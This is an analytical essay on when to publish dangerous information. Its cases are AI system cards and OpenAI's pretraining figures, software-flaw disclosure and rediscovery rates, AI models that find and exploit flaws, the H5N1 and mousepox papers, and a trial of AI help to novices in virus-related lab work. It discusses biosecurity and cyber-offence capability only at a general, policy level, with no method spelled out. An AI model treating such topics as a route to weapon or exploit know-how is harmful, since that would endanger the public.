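Structured access also makes some repairs much easier. If a developer notices a wording that gets past its chatbot's safeguards, it can block that wording for everyone at once, whereas nobody can recall a published recipe. To notice such wordings, the developer has to monitor what its users do. Outside researchers also need the company's permission to study the model, including those who expect to find something embarrassing to the company.

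### What system cards leave out

If the public can't examine a model directly, it has to rely largely on what the developer reports, usually in a system card. The American definition used in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* includes two dangers that developers commonly test for. A model could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain biological and other weapons of mass destruction, or it could automatically find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets. A developer's safety policy typically sets thresholds for such abilities, and the developer then states whether a model has reached them.

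OpenAI gave a warning of this kind before it released Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the model might meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A hospital's IT staff could reasonably respond by installing updates faster and checking the backups. Criminals also learned that such a model was possible, but most of those interested in AI would have expected that already.

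Outsiders can't check much from a threshold alone, though. They can't tell whether "might meet" reflects one lucky result or hundreds, or how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out. To judge that, they need the material most sensitive to publish. When ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out the transcripts, the design of the agents and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought the group should eventually publish considerably more.

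Reports on how much AI speeds up AI research have the same problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared two recent estimates for Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.5 times or more. About six weeks later, after a long investigation inside the company, METR reported that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the change.

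METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public version also omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. There may be a good reason for the redaction, since an analysis of what limits Anthropic's research could help its rivals decide where to spend their money. But a sceptic would need to see that analysis, so readers have to take METR's word for the most alarming part of the report.

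System cards normally accompany releases, so they also leave a gap for internal-only models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, the pace of progress hadn't changed. The results for internal models show that it had accelerated. People who relied on system cards would therefore have learned this late, even if every card was accurate.

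### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that AI companies usually treat as trade secrets. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of documents. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

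The measure is called log-perplexity. A model reads the sample one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *q* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln *q* over the whole sample

A lower score means better predictions, and a perfect predictor would score 0. If the score uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of *e*^−0.99, or about 37%.

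| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | New ability, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing them is having a successor to the current method of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. As Exame pointed out, he announced no agreement, and he expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not propose that range as the limit.

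He admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The figures contain no training method, data or code, so they are of almost no use to a criminal, though rival developers can learn a fair amount from them.

They can see how fast OpenAI is moving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, a company starting from 0.76 would reach Pachocki's range in about five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the old rate.

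Rivals can also see where OpenAI's earlier progress came from. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although the models are almost three years apart. Most of the improvement in those years must therefore have come from later stages of training, especially teaching models to reason. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A competitor that had decided better pretraining was no longer worth the money now has a good reason to reconsider. In Bostrom's terms, this is an idea hazard, because the figures show that pretraining can still be improved but not how to do it.

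Microsoft got the most precise information because it had access to OpenAI's test sample and divides text into tokens in the same way, so it could compare its own model directly. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Microsoft described as roughly similar to the score of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies can't make this comparison unless OpenAI shares the sample, because scores from different samples don't measure the same thing.

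That is a weakness if the aim is a common limit, and Pachocki lists others. The measure doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach on a given sample, so progress may appear to slow near that minimum even as small improvements in the score bring larger increases in ability. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden change in 2026 could be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

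Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also wanted to stay in the news and to set the standard that its competitors would follow. Both motives are plausible, and neither makes the figures less useful. A company may release commercially sensitive information if it expects a larger benefit, so OpenAI's release doesn't quite support some commentators' argument that the information can't be very sensitive and that Anthropic should now publish its own. Anthropic may also have a legal reason for silence, unrelated to keeping information from attackers. Mowshowitz says that it had recently sold shares to the public for the first time, and that securities law might make new disclosures risky for it until at least mid-December.

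Christiano's argument fits these figures better than it fits a report on biological weapons, because the main danger of publishing them is that rivals will speed up. The benefit of publishing them is harder to judge. Pachocki himself doesn't know which abilities will appear at 0.70, so governments can take the number as a warning that something is coming, but a hospital or a water company can't use it to work out what to prepare for.

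### When the idea is most of the secret

Simple arithmetic shows when a warning is safe. Suppose an attacker has to think of a kind of attack and then obtain the means to carry it out. Let *i* be the chance that they have the idea without help, and *m* the chance that they then obtain the means. Without a warning, the chance of an attack is *i* × *m*. A warning that gives away the idea raises the chance of having it to 1, so the chance of an attack becomes *m*.

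If most attackers already suspect the danger but the means are very hard to get, *i* might be 0.9 and *m* 0.01 (all figures here are invented). A warning then raises the chance of an attack from 0.9% to 1%, and a modest improvement in defences would make up for that. But if hardly anyone would think of the attack and half of those who did could carry it out, *i* might be 0.01 and *m* 0.5. A warning then raises the chance from 0.5% to 50%, and public preparation would have to remove nearly all of the danger to justify it.

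An AI model that is good at hacking is close to the first case as long as its developer controls the weights. Criminals have long expected such models, and few of them have the money and skill to build one. Encryption is another example. In late 2026 several US agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. This followed recent advances that Mowshowitz was still trying to assess in *AI #197*. The urgency may have been a sign that existing codes were weaker than people had thought. But experts had known for decades that quantum computers might break them, and the warning gave defenders something specific to do.

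A new way of misusing ordinary biological equipment could be close to the second case. Even one published sentence might then reveal too much, and the finder would do better to tell a few people who can prepare a defence. Secrecy would make it harder for others to check the finder's judgement, so the group should include someone able and willing to say so if the idea wouldn't work.

The value of *m* also changes. Abilities that only the most advanced models have today may reach cheaper or open-weight models later, when the warning is already public. A developer that announces a dangerous ability while the means are scarce gives defenders time to prepare, but it cannot take the announcement back if they don't use that time.

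## Software flaws and whether publication leads to repair

The claim that publication helps defenders should be strongest in computer security, where repairs are usually easiest. Researchers in the field have argued for decades about how to report flaws, and have tried to measure how often someone else would have found the same flaw.

### From private warnings to a deadline

People who found a flaw used to report it privately to the company that made the software (the vendor), then wait for a repair that might never come. Repairs take skilled people's time, and customers can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of, so a vendor lost little by ignoring the report. Meanwhile, customers stayed exposed to anyone else who had found the flaw.

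In the 1990s some researchers lost patience and began posting flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice known as full disclosure. Vendors then had to answer to worried customers. But criminals could read the lists too, and until a repair was ready, they could attack anyone who used the software.

Coordinated disclosure tries to keep pressure on vendors without giving criminals that head start. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor privately and sets a date for publishing the details, usually 90 days later. The vendor has until then to fix the flaw, and if it doesn't, it faces the same embarrassment as under full disclosure.

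A deadline works only if vendors believe the finder will publish when it passes. Tech Brew reports that Google and Microsoft fell out in 2015 after Google disclosed a flaw under its rigid 90-day policy. A finder who never grants extensions will sometimes publish just before a repair is ready, but granting every request means waiting indefinitely again.

A long deadline also gives other people more time to find the flaw. If nobody else is likely to find it, the vendor can safely take a year, but if criminals will probably find it next month, 90 days is far too long.

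Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, argued that finding and repairing flaws did little good in the long run. One reason to doubt the value of a repair is that attackers can study it, work out what was wrong and attack everyone who hasn't installed it. The repair may therefore do more harm than good if nobody else would have found the flaw, but that reasoning fails if other people often find the same flaws.

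### How often two people find the same flaw

Separate teams sometimes find the same flaw at almost the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other in 2014. Two studies published in 2017 tried to establish how common this is.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained rare data from a private group that looks for flaws and writes exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that relied on zero-days, flaws that have no public repair and that the vendor may not know about. Ablon and Bogart checked which of these flaws other people had since found and made public.

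In a typical year, others exposed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. The yearly figure varied a great deal, and the risk was higher for newly found flaws. Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits lasted from the 127 whose starting date and fate were clear enough to follow. The average was 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted over nine and a half years. The yearly figure is low partly because a stock of secret flaws contains many old ones that have already survived their riskiest period.

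In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead used vendors' records of reported flaws. They studied almost only flaws that the vendors rated high or critical in severity, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it.

| Software | Flaws examined | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
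| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. Herr and colleagues originally reported a rate of up to 19.6% for 2016, then found that some of the Chrome flaws they had counted as rediscovered had been reported twice by Google's own automatic testing system or by the same person. They also withdrew a widely noticed estimate that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government had kept secret and others had rediscovered.

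Even after the correction, their overall rate is more than twice Ablon and Bogart's. The two studies looked at different people. The private group needed flaws that would stay secret, and probably searched in different places and used different methods than people who report flaws to vendors. Many of the people who reported flaws in Chrome were using similar automatic tools on the same program, often in the hope of a reward, so it isn't surprising that they found the same flaws.

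Both studies also missed some rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could count a second finder only until the vendor published a repair, because few people report a flaw after that. For some open-source projects, this period may be as short as seven days. Ablon and Bogart could count only flaws that somebody had made public. If a foreign intelligence agency had found one of the 207 flaws and kept quiet about it, the flaw would still have looked secret.

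So neither study measured what a government most needs to know, which is how many of the flaws it keeps secret its enemies also know about. A leak of American hacking tools by a group called the Shadow Brokers gives limited evidence. Herr and colleagues note that of five serious flaws in the leak, attackers had already used one, which the vendor had repaired. That would be a rate of 20%, but they advise scepticism because nobody outside the NSA knows how many other flaws it held.

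### Whether a government should keep a flaw

Governments use zero-days for spying and police work, and they lose that use if they tell the vendor. In the United States, agencies with different interests decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) whether to keep each flaw secret or report it to the vendor for repair. They must consider how useful the flaw is to an operation, how much work went into the exploit and whether reporting the flaw would reveal how an agency operates. They must weigh these against the chance that someone else will find the flaw and use it against Americans.

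Suppose an agency would gather intelligence worth £5 million over the next year by using a software flaw, and a hostile government that found the flaw would do £50 million of damage. If *r* is the chance that a hostile government finds it during the year, the expected damage from keeping the flaw secret is *r* × £50 million. Keeping it secret is worthwhile only if *r* is below 10%.

At Ablon and Bogart's rate of 5.76%, the expected damage is about £2.9 million, so the agency should keep the flaw secret. At the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, it is about £6.4 million, so the agency should report the flaw. But both figures are based on the assumption that everyone who rediscovers the flaw is hostile. If only half of them are, the agency should keep it secret at either rate. The agency therefore also needs an estimate of who else is looking for the flaw before it can decide.

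The choice also depends on how long the agency plans to keep the flaw. If the yearly rates stayed constant, the chance that someone else would find it within five years would be about 26% at the lower rate (1 − (1 − 0.0576)^5) and about 49% at the higher one. An agency that reviewed the flaw once and then forgot about it would therefore be taking a much larger risk than the yearly rate.

People drew opposite lessons from the two studies. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even agencies acting in good faith would seldom vote to share the flaws the NSA holds. When the original figures came out, Trey Herr told CyberScoop that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more aggressively.

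Ablon and Bogart give two possible explanations for why two searchers rarely find the same flaw, and either can support secrecy. Flaws may be very hard to find, so reporting one removes little danger. Or software may contain so many flaws that an attacker who loses one will soon find another. They also give the opposing view, that any chance of an enemy finding the flaw is too much because the consequences could be severe. This view applies the strong principle again, this time to rule out secrecy.

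### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but that fewer than 1% of its potential findings had been fully patched. The researchers could therefore describe very few of these findings without helping attackers.

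Anthropic followed the custom of giving maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software) 90 days before it published a flaw. If a fix came sooner, Anthropic would wait about 45 days after the fix to give users time to install it.

Six weeks later, in its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws in open-source software and that maintainers had repaired 75 of them, or about 14%. Anthropic noted that most of the 90-day periods were far from over and that it had probably missed some repairs. But it also admitted that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to send reports more slowly.

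By 2 November the totals had grown enormously. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for flaws of every severity found by its models:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that check | 3,225 |
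| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. This isn't directly comparable with the 14% figure from May, which covered only serious flaws. A repair protects users only after they install it.

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, or about 7.5 each. According to the May update, a high or critical flaw took two weeks to repair on average. If a volunteer received seven such reports on the same day and dealt with them one after another, they would finish the last repair after 14 weeks, eight days past the 90-day deadline.

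People's ability to check the findings also limits how quickly flaws are repaired. By the time Anthropic's researchers had confirmed and reported the first flaw that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox, the model had found fifty more ways to crash the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged them to send everything at once. This was practical because Mozilla has its own security staff. It later repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

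Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster than the volunteers. Anthropic said in May that customers of its Claude Security service had repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a publicly available model. They could change their code as soon as they found a problem, whereas a volunteer had to receive a report from a stranger, understand it and decide whether to believe it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

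Meanwhile, attackers may need less time. Ablon and Bogart found that experts took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit once they had a suitable flaw. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. In a test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already repaired, the previous model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

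These are a developer's accounts of its own model, and an exploit for a test version of a browser may not defeat all of the real browser's protections. But governments have also begun to set very short deadlines for repairs. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies three days to deal with a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on flaw reporting.

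AI probably also makes rediscovery more common, though nobody seems to have measured this. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of the model to look at a different file, partly so that the copies wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times. Attackers with a similar model and the same public code could easily find the same flaws. If so, the 2017 rediscovery rates are now too low, and secrecy protects people for less time than it used to.

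In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed high or critical flaws that it had not yet reported. It did not mean to keep them secret, but until it reports a flaw, users are no safer than if a spy agency were holding it. At the two rates from 2017, others would find about 48 to 105 of them within a year. Sending reports more slowly helps maintainers cope, but leaves more flaws unreported.

Anthropic has since shortened its 90-day deadline, but only for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, high and critical flaws will normally become public after 30 days and others after 45, or sooner if a repair is ready. The company may allow 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress. When attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. After a repair, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing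 the full technical details.

The shorter deadlines make sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws, but they work only if maintainers can make repairs faster. A volunteer who takes two weeks to repair each serious flaw could repair only two in 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project, which should prevent the worst cases. But if a project has nobody available to make repairs, a deadline can't speed them up, and publishing the flaw only helps attackers find it.

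Secrecy among the defenders also caused problems. The large organisations that first received Mythos Preview had confidentiality agreements, which Tech Brew reported they had requested themselves. In May, Anthropic let them share their findings more widely. Quartz (2026) reported that this followed pressure from lawmakers and others, who argued that smaller organisations would suffer if nobody could warn them. For example, a bank that learns of a flaw in software it shares with a thousand smaller banks can repair its own systems, but the others stay exposed until somebody tells them.

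### How to prove that a secret report exists

In April Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws but refused to describe nearly all of them. Carlini and colleagues recognised that this made their claims hard to check, so they published hash commitments.

A hash function is a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. The same document always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the document, or write a second document with the same fingerprint. Anthropic's dashboard uses a standard function called SHA-3-512. The procedure is as follows:

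1. Anthropic writes a report about a flaw and keeps it secret.
2. It runs the report through the hash function and publishes the fingerprint.
3. It sends the report privately to the maintainer, who repairs the flaw.
4. When the waiting period is over, it publishes the report.
5. Anyone can run the published report through the same function and compare the result with the earlier fingerprint.

If the two match, Anthropic had that exact report when it published the fingerprint. It can't have read about the flaw elsewhere afterwards and then claimed to have known already.

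The fingerprint reveals almost nothing to an attacker if the report is hard to guess. If the report contained only the name of a program, an attacker could hash the names of well-known programs until one matched the fingerprint. Writing a long report prevents this, and so does adding a random number to a short one.

Outsiders have to be careful with the "date committed" on each dashboard entry, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the company calculated or published the fingerprint. If a fingerprint dated 1 August first appears on 1 October, it proves only that the report existed by 1 October, and proving even that requires an independent copy of the page.

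A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the report is correct. Anyone can hash a mistaken report, or one that calls a trivial flaw critical. The 7,349 entries on the dashboard in November therefore did not prove that Anthropic had found 7,349 real flaws. A dishonest company could publish fingerprints of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries on the list, marked as such, so outsiders can at least count them.

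People have to read the model's reports to judge whether they are correct. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that professional reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The May update covered 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, confirmed that 90.6% were real but that only 62.4% were high or critical. The 89% and 62.4% figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the second is a good reason not to rely on the model's ratings without checking them. By November the firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had checked. However, Anthropic hired those firms and sends them the findings that look most serious first, so the unchecked ones may well be less reliable.

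The public list also lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises. In June the security company VulnCheck used it to show that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them, and that another 168 would reach it within a month. Outsiders could not have known that any were late without the list's fingerprints and dates. VulnCheck also thought that parts of the disclosure policy contradicted each other.

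### An ability that nobody can patch

Even a software flaw can't always be repaired. Thirteen of the 207 exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied used flaws in products that vendors no longer maintained, so the vendors would never fix them.

A model's general ability to find flaws is harder still to remove. Anthropic can restrict access to its own model and block some requests, but this doesn't affect other companies' models. Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. The ability came from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without help, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Other developers are trying to make the same improvements, so they can expect their models to gain the same ability.

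Nobody can patch that ability, so announcing it can only prompt people to repair the flaws that such models would find. That work has no obvious end, because programmers add flaws whenever they write new software. A program's maintainers may deal with everything on Anthropic's list within 90 days, but a better model may then find other flaws.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the end. They compare the new models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random data to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but developers now rely on them to find flaws first. Developers could likewise use AI models to remove most flaws before releasing a program, while it has no users to protect and they don't have to wait for volunteers. That would do little for the software already running in hospitals and power stations, where somebody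 still has to install each repair.

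## Dangerous biology, where repair is slow or impossible

Nobody can patch the human immune system the way a company patches a browser. A new vaccine often takes years to develop, then needs factories to make it and clinics to deliver it, and may not protect people well. If publication leads to repair less often in biology than in computing, the case for withholding information should be stronger in biology.

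Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, support this view with an invented example. Suppose that one design for a new biological weapon accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that the design will become common knowledge in ten years whatever anyone does. The world then faces the danger for 20 of the 30 years. If somebody publishes the design today, it faces the danger for all 30, and the risk from that design rises by half. The total risk of catastrophe therefore rises by 2.5% of its present size. (The guidance calls this 2.5 percentage points, which overstates it. If the total risk were 10%, it would rise to 10.25%.)

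The example assumes that the extra ten years' warning doesn't help defenders. If they used it to cut the yearly danger from the design by more than a third, early publication would be safer, because two thirds of 30 is 20. Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that a warning would usually help this much. Many of the best precautions, such as cleaner indoor air and protective equipment, work against a wide range of diseases, so governments have reason to pursue them without hearing about any particular weapon. But Bakerlee and Alexanian would still consider telling a few people who could develop a countermeasure.

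### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

The best-known dispute over withholding information in biology concerned H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, of which 454 were fatal. That is about 53%, though the paper says 58%. The 1918 influenza had a fatality rate of only about 2.5%, but it spread so easily that it killed at least 50 million people. H5N1 did not spread reliably from person to person.

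In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his group had altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. He called the experiment "stupid" and the result "very bad news", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The US government had funded both. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

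The two groups had shown that a form of H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals, but not that it would spread between people. Scientists later argued about what the ferret experiments had proved.

American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, to review the papers. The board had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Authorised researchers would still receive the full versions. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes the request as unprecedented in scientific research. The board feared that someone might use the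 papers to start a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918.

Critics of publication said that the scientists had created a danger instead of studying an existing one, and that the published sequences would make it much easier to produce a damaging strain. Supporters answered that a similar virus might evolve naturally. Every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in some wild strain, though no single strain had them all, so health officials who knew which mutations to look for might catch a dangerous strain early. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as a second adversary, since publication helps a human attacker while secrecy hampers the people watching for a natural pandemic.

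The disagreement therefore depended partly on how much knowing the mutations would help with monitoring. In December the board had considered this benefit, along with possible treatments and vaccines, and judged that the benefits did not justify the risk, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

Within a few months the board changed its mind. After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts, which included more detail about how easily the altered viruses spread. This time the board recommended publishing everything. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* later published Fouchier's.

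*One Study, Two Paths* gives two reasons for the reversal. The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. It had also found that redaction wouldn't work in practice. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to those who needed them and that "no agency was willing to take it on". So the journals had to either publish the details in full or withhold them from almost everyone, including many of the people working on flu defences.

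The dispute also began after Fouchier had announced his result, so the board could protect only the method, and its request gave the story more publicity. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy can reveal to attackers which approaches experts fear most.

According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a group of 40 flu researchers responded by beginning a moratorium on this kind of work, which lasted a year. The US government later introduced policies for vetting proposed experiments before funding them. Neither side persuaded the other about the papers, and time alone may not settle the matter, because even if the board was right to fear a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, none would happen 999 times out of a thousand.

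### Mousepox, horsepox and a withheld toxin

Australian researchers had faced a similar decision in 2001. While looking for a way to control mice, they altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and found that it killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. People worried that a similar change to smallpox might defeat the human vaccine. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. Some experts later said that the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs, which are a kind of repair but take much longer to develop than a software patch.

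In 2005 scientists published the completed genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus and an account of rebuilding it. In 2018 another group published its synthesis of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. Neither virus was circulating, so these papers were harder to defend as a way to watch for natural mutations. Lewis and colleagues mention the horsepox synthesis as a sign that existing oversight sometimes fails, and Bakerlee and Alexanian's reading list includes an article on whether it was a case of the unilateralist's curse.

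In 2013 a different group of scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence from public databases until somebody had developed an antitoxin. But few laboratories could work on an antitoxin without the sequence or samples, so the condition for ending the secrecy was hard to meet.

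When other laboratories received the bacteria, they found that the toxin was less unusual than the first group had thought and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Secrecy had prolonged a false alarm. Mill and Millidge would have predicted this, and it happened in biology, where secrecy is supposed to be easiest to justify. The delay probably did little lasting harm because the danger turned out to be small, but a similar delay with a real threat could have left people without a treatment.

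### Judging the hazard before the experiment

Lewis and colleagues conclude from these cases that scientists should try to predict dangerous results before doing the work, estimate how much the information would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and then disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the malicious ones.

Their first point would have helped with H5N1. Fouchier's group set out to learn whether the virus could spread between mammals, so someone could have decided beforehand what to do if it did. The mousepox result was more of a surprise, although another Australian group claimed it could have been predicted. Scientists also have a reason to put off the question, because withholding a paper seldom helps them get promoted.

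Lewis and colleagues suggest estimating how much a result would help an attacker by thinking of a weapon as a puzzle with several pieces. Suppose an attacker needs three, and has a 90% chance of finding each of the first two but only a 1% chance of finding the third. The chance of finding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.8%. Publishing one of the easy pieces raises that chance to 0.9%, while publishing the hard one raises it to 81%. The hard piece could be an experimental result, but it could also be a widely useful technique or practical know-how that nobody has written down.

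The same information can also become more dangerous with time. A genetic sequence is of little use to an attacker who cannot make the virus, but it becomes more useful as making DNA gets cheaper. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise scientists to consider likely future techniques as well as present ones, and to treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution. They also say that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. The toxin case illustrates this, because secrecy delayed that kind of information.

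On the third point, the worst outcome, they think the toxin was more likely to become a weapon of terror than to cause a global catastrophe, so at least limited disclosure may have been right. A vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so they think publishing the mousepox result needed a much stronger justification.

Talking about danger in general terms can also do harm. According to Bakerlee and Alexanian, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote in 1999 that his organisation had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. Western officials had in effect recommended the weapons to al-Qaeda, even though no paper had given it a method.

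### Whether information is what attackers lack

Anyone can download the genome of the smallpox virus, and some people argue from this that secrecy about biology is mostly pointless. If the genome is public and nobody uses it, they reason, something other than a lack of information must be stopping attackers. Attackers also need a laboratory, materials and skill. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

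The argument is partly right. When the smallpox genome became public in the 1990s, it was easy to get, but the other things needed to make the virus were very hard to get. The horsepox paper later showed that scientists could build a related virus from manufactured DNA, so the genome is probably more hazardous now than it was.

AI might also supply some of the missing skill by answering a beginner's questions at every step. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked some answers.

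For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is a common research tool that isn't known to cause disease. They received the goal of each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

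Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

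Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or made success more than two and a half times as likely. People with the models also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching.

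The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they observed, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

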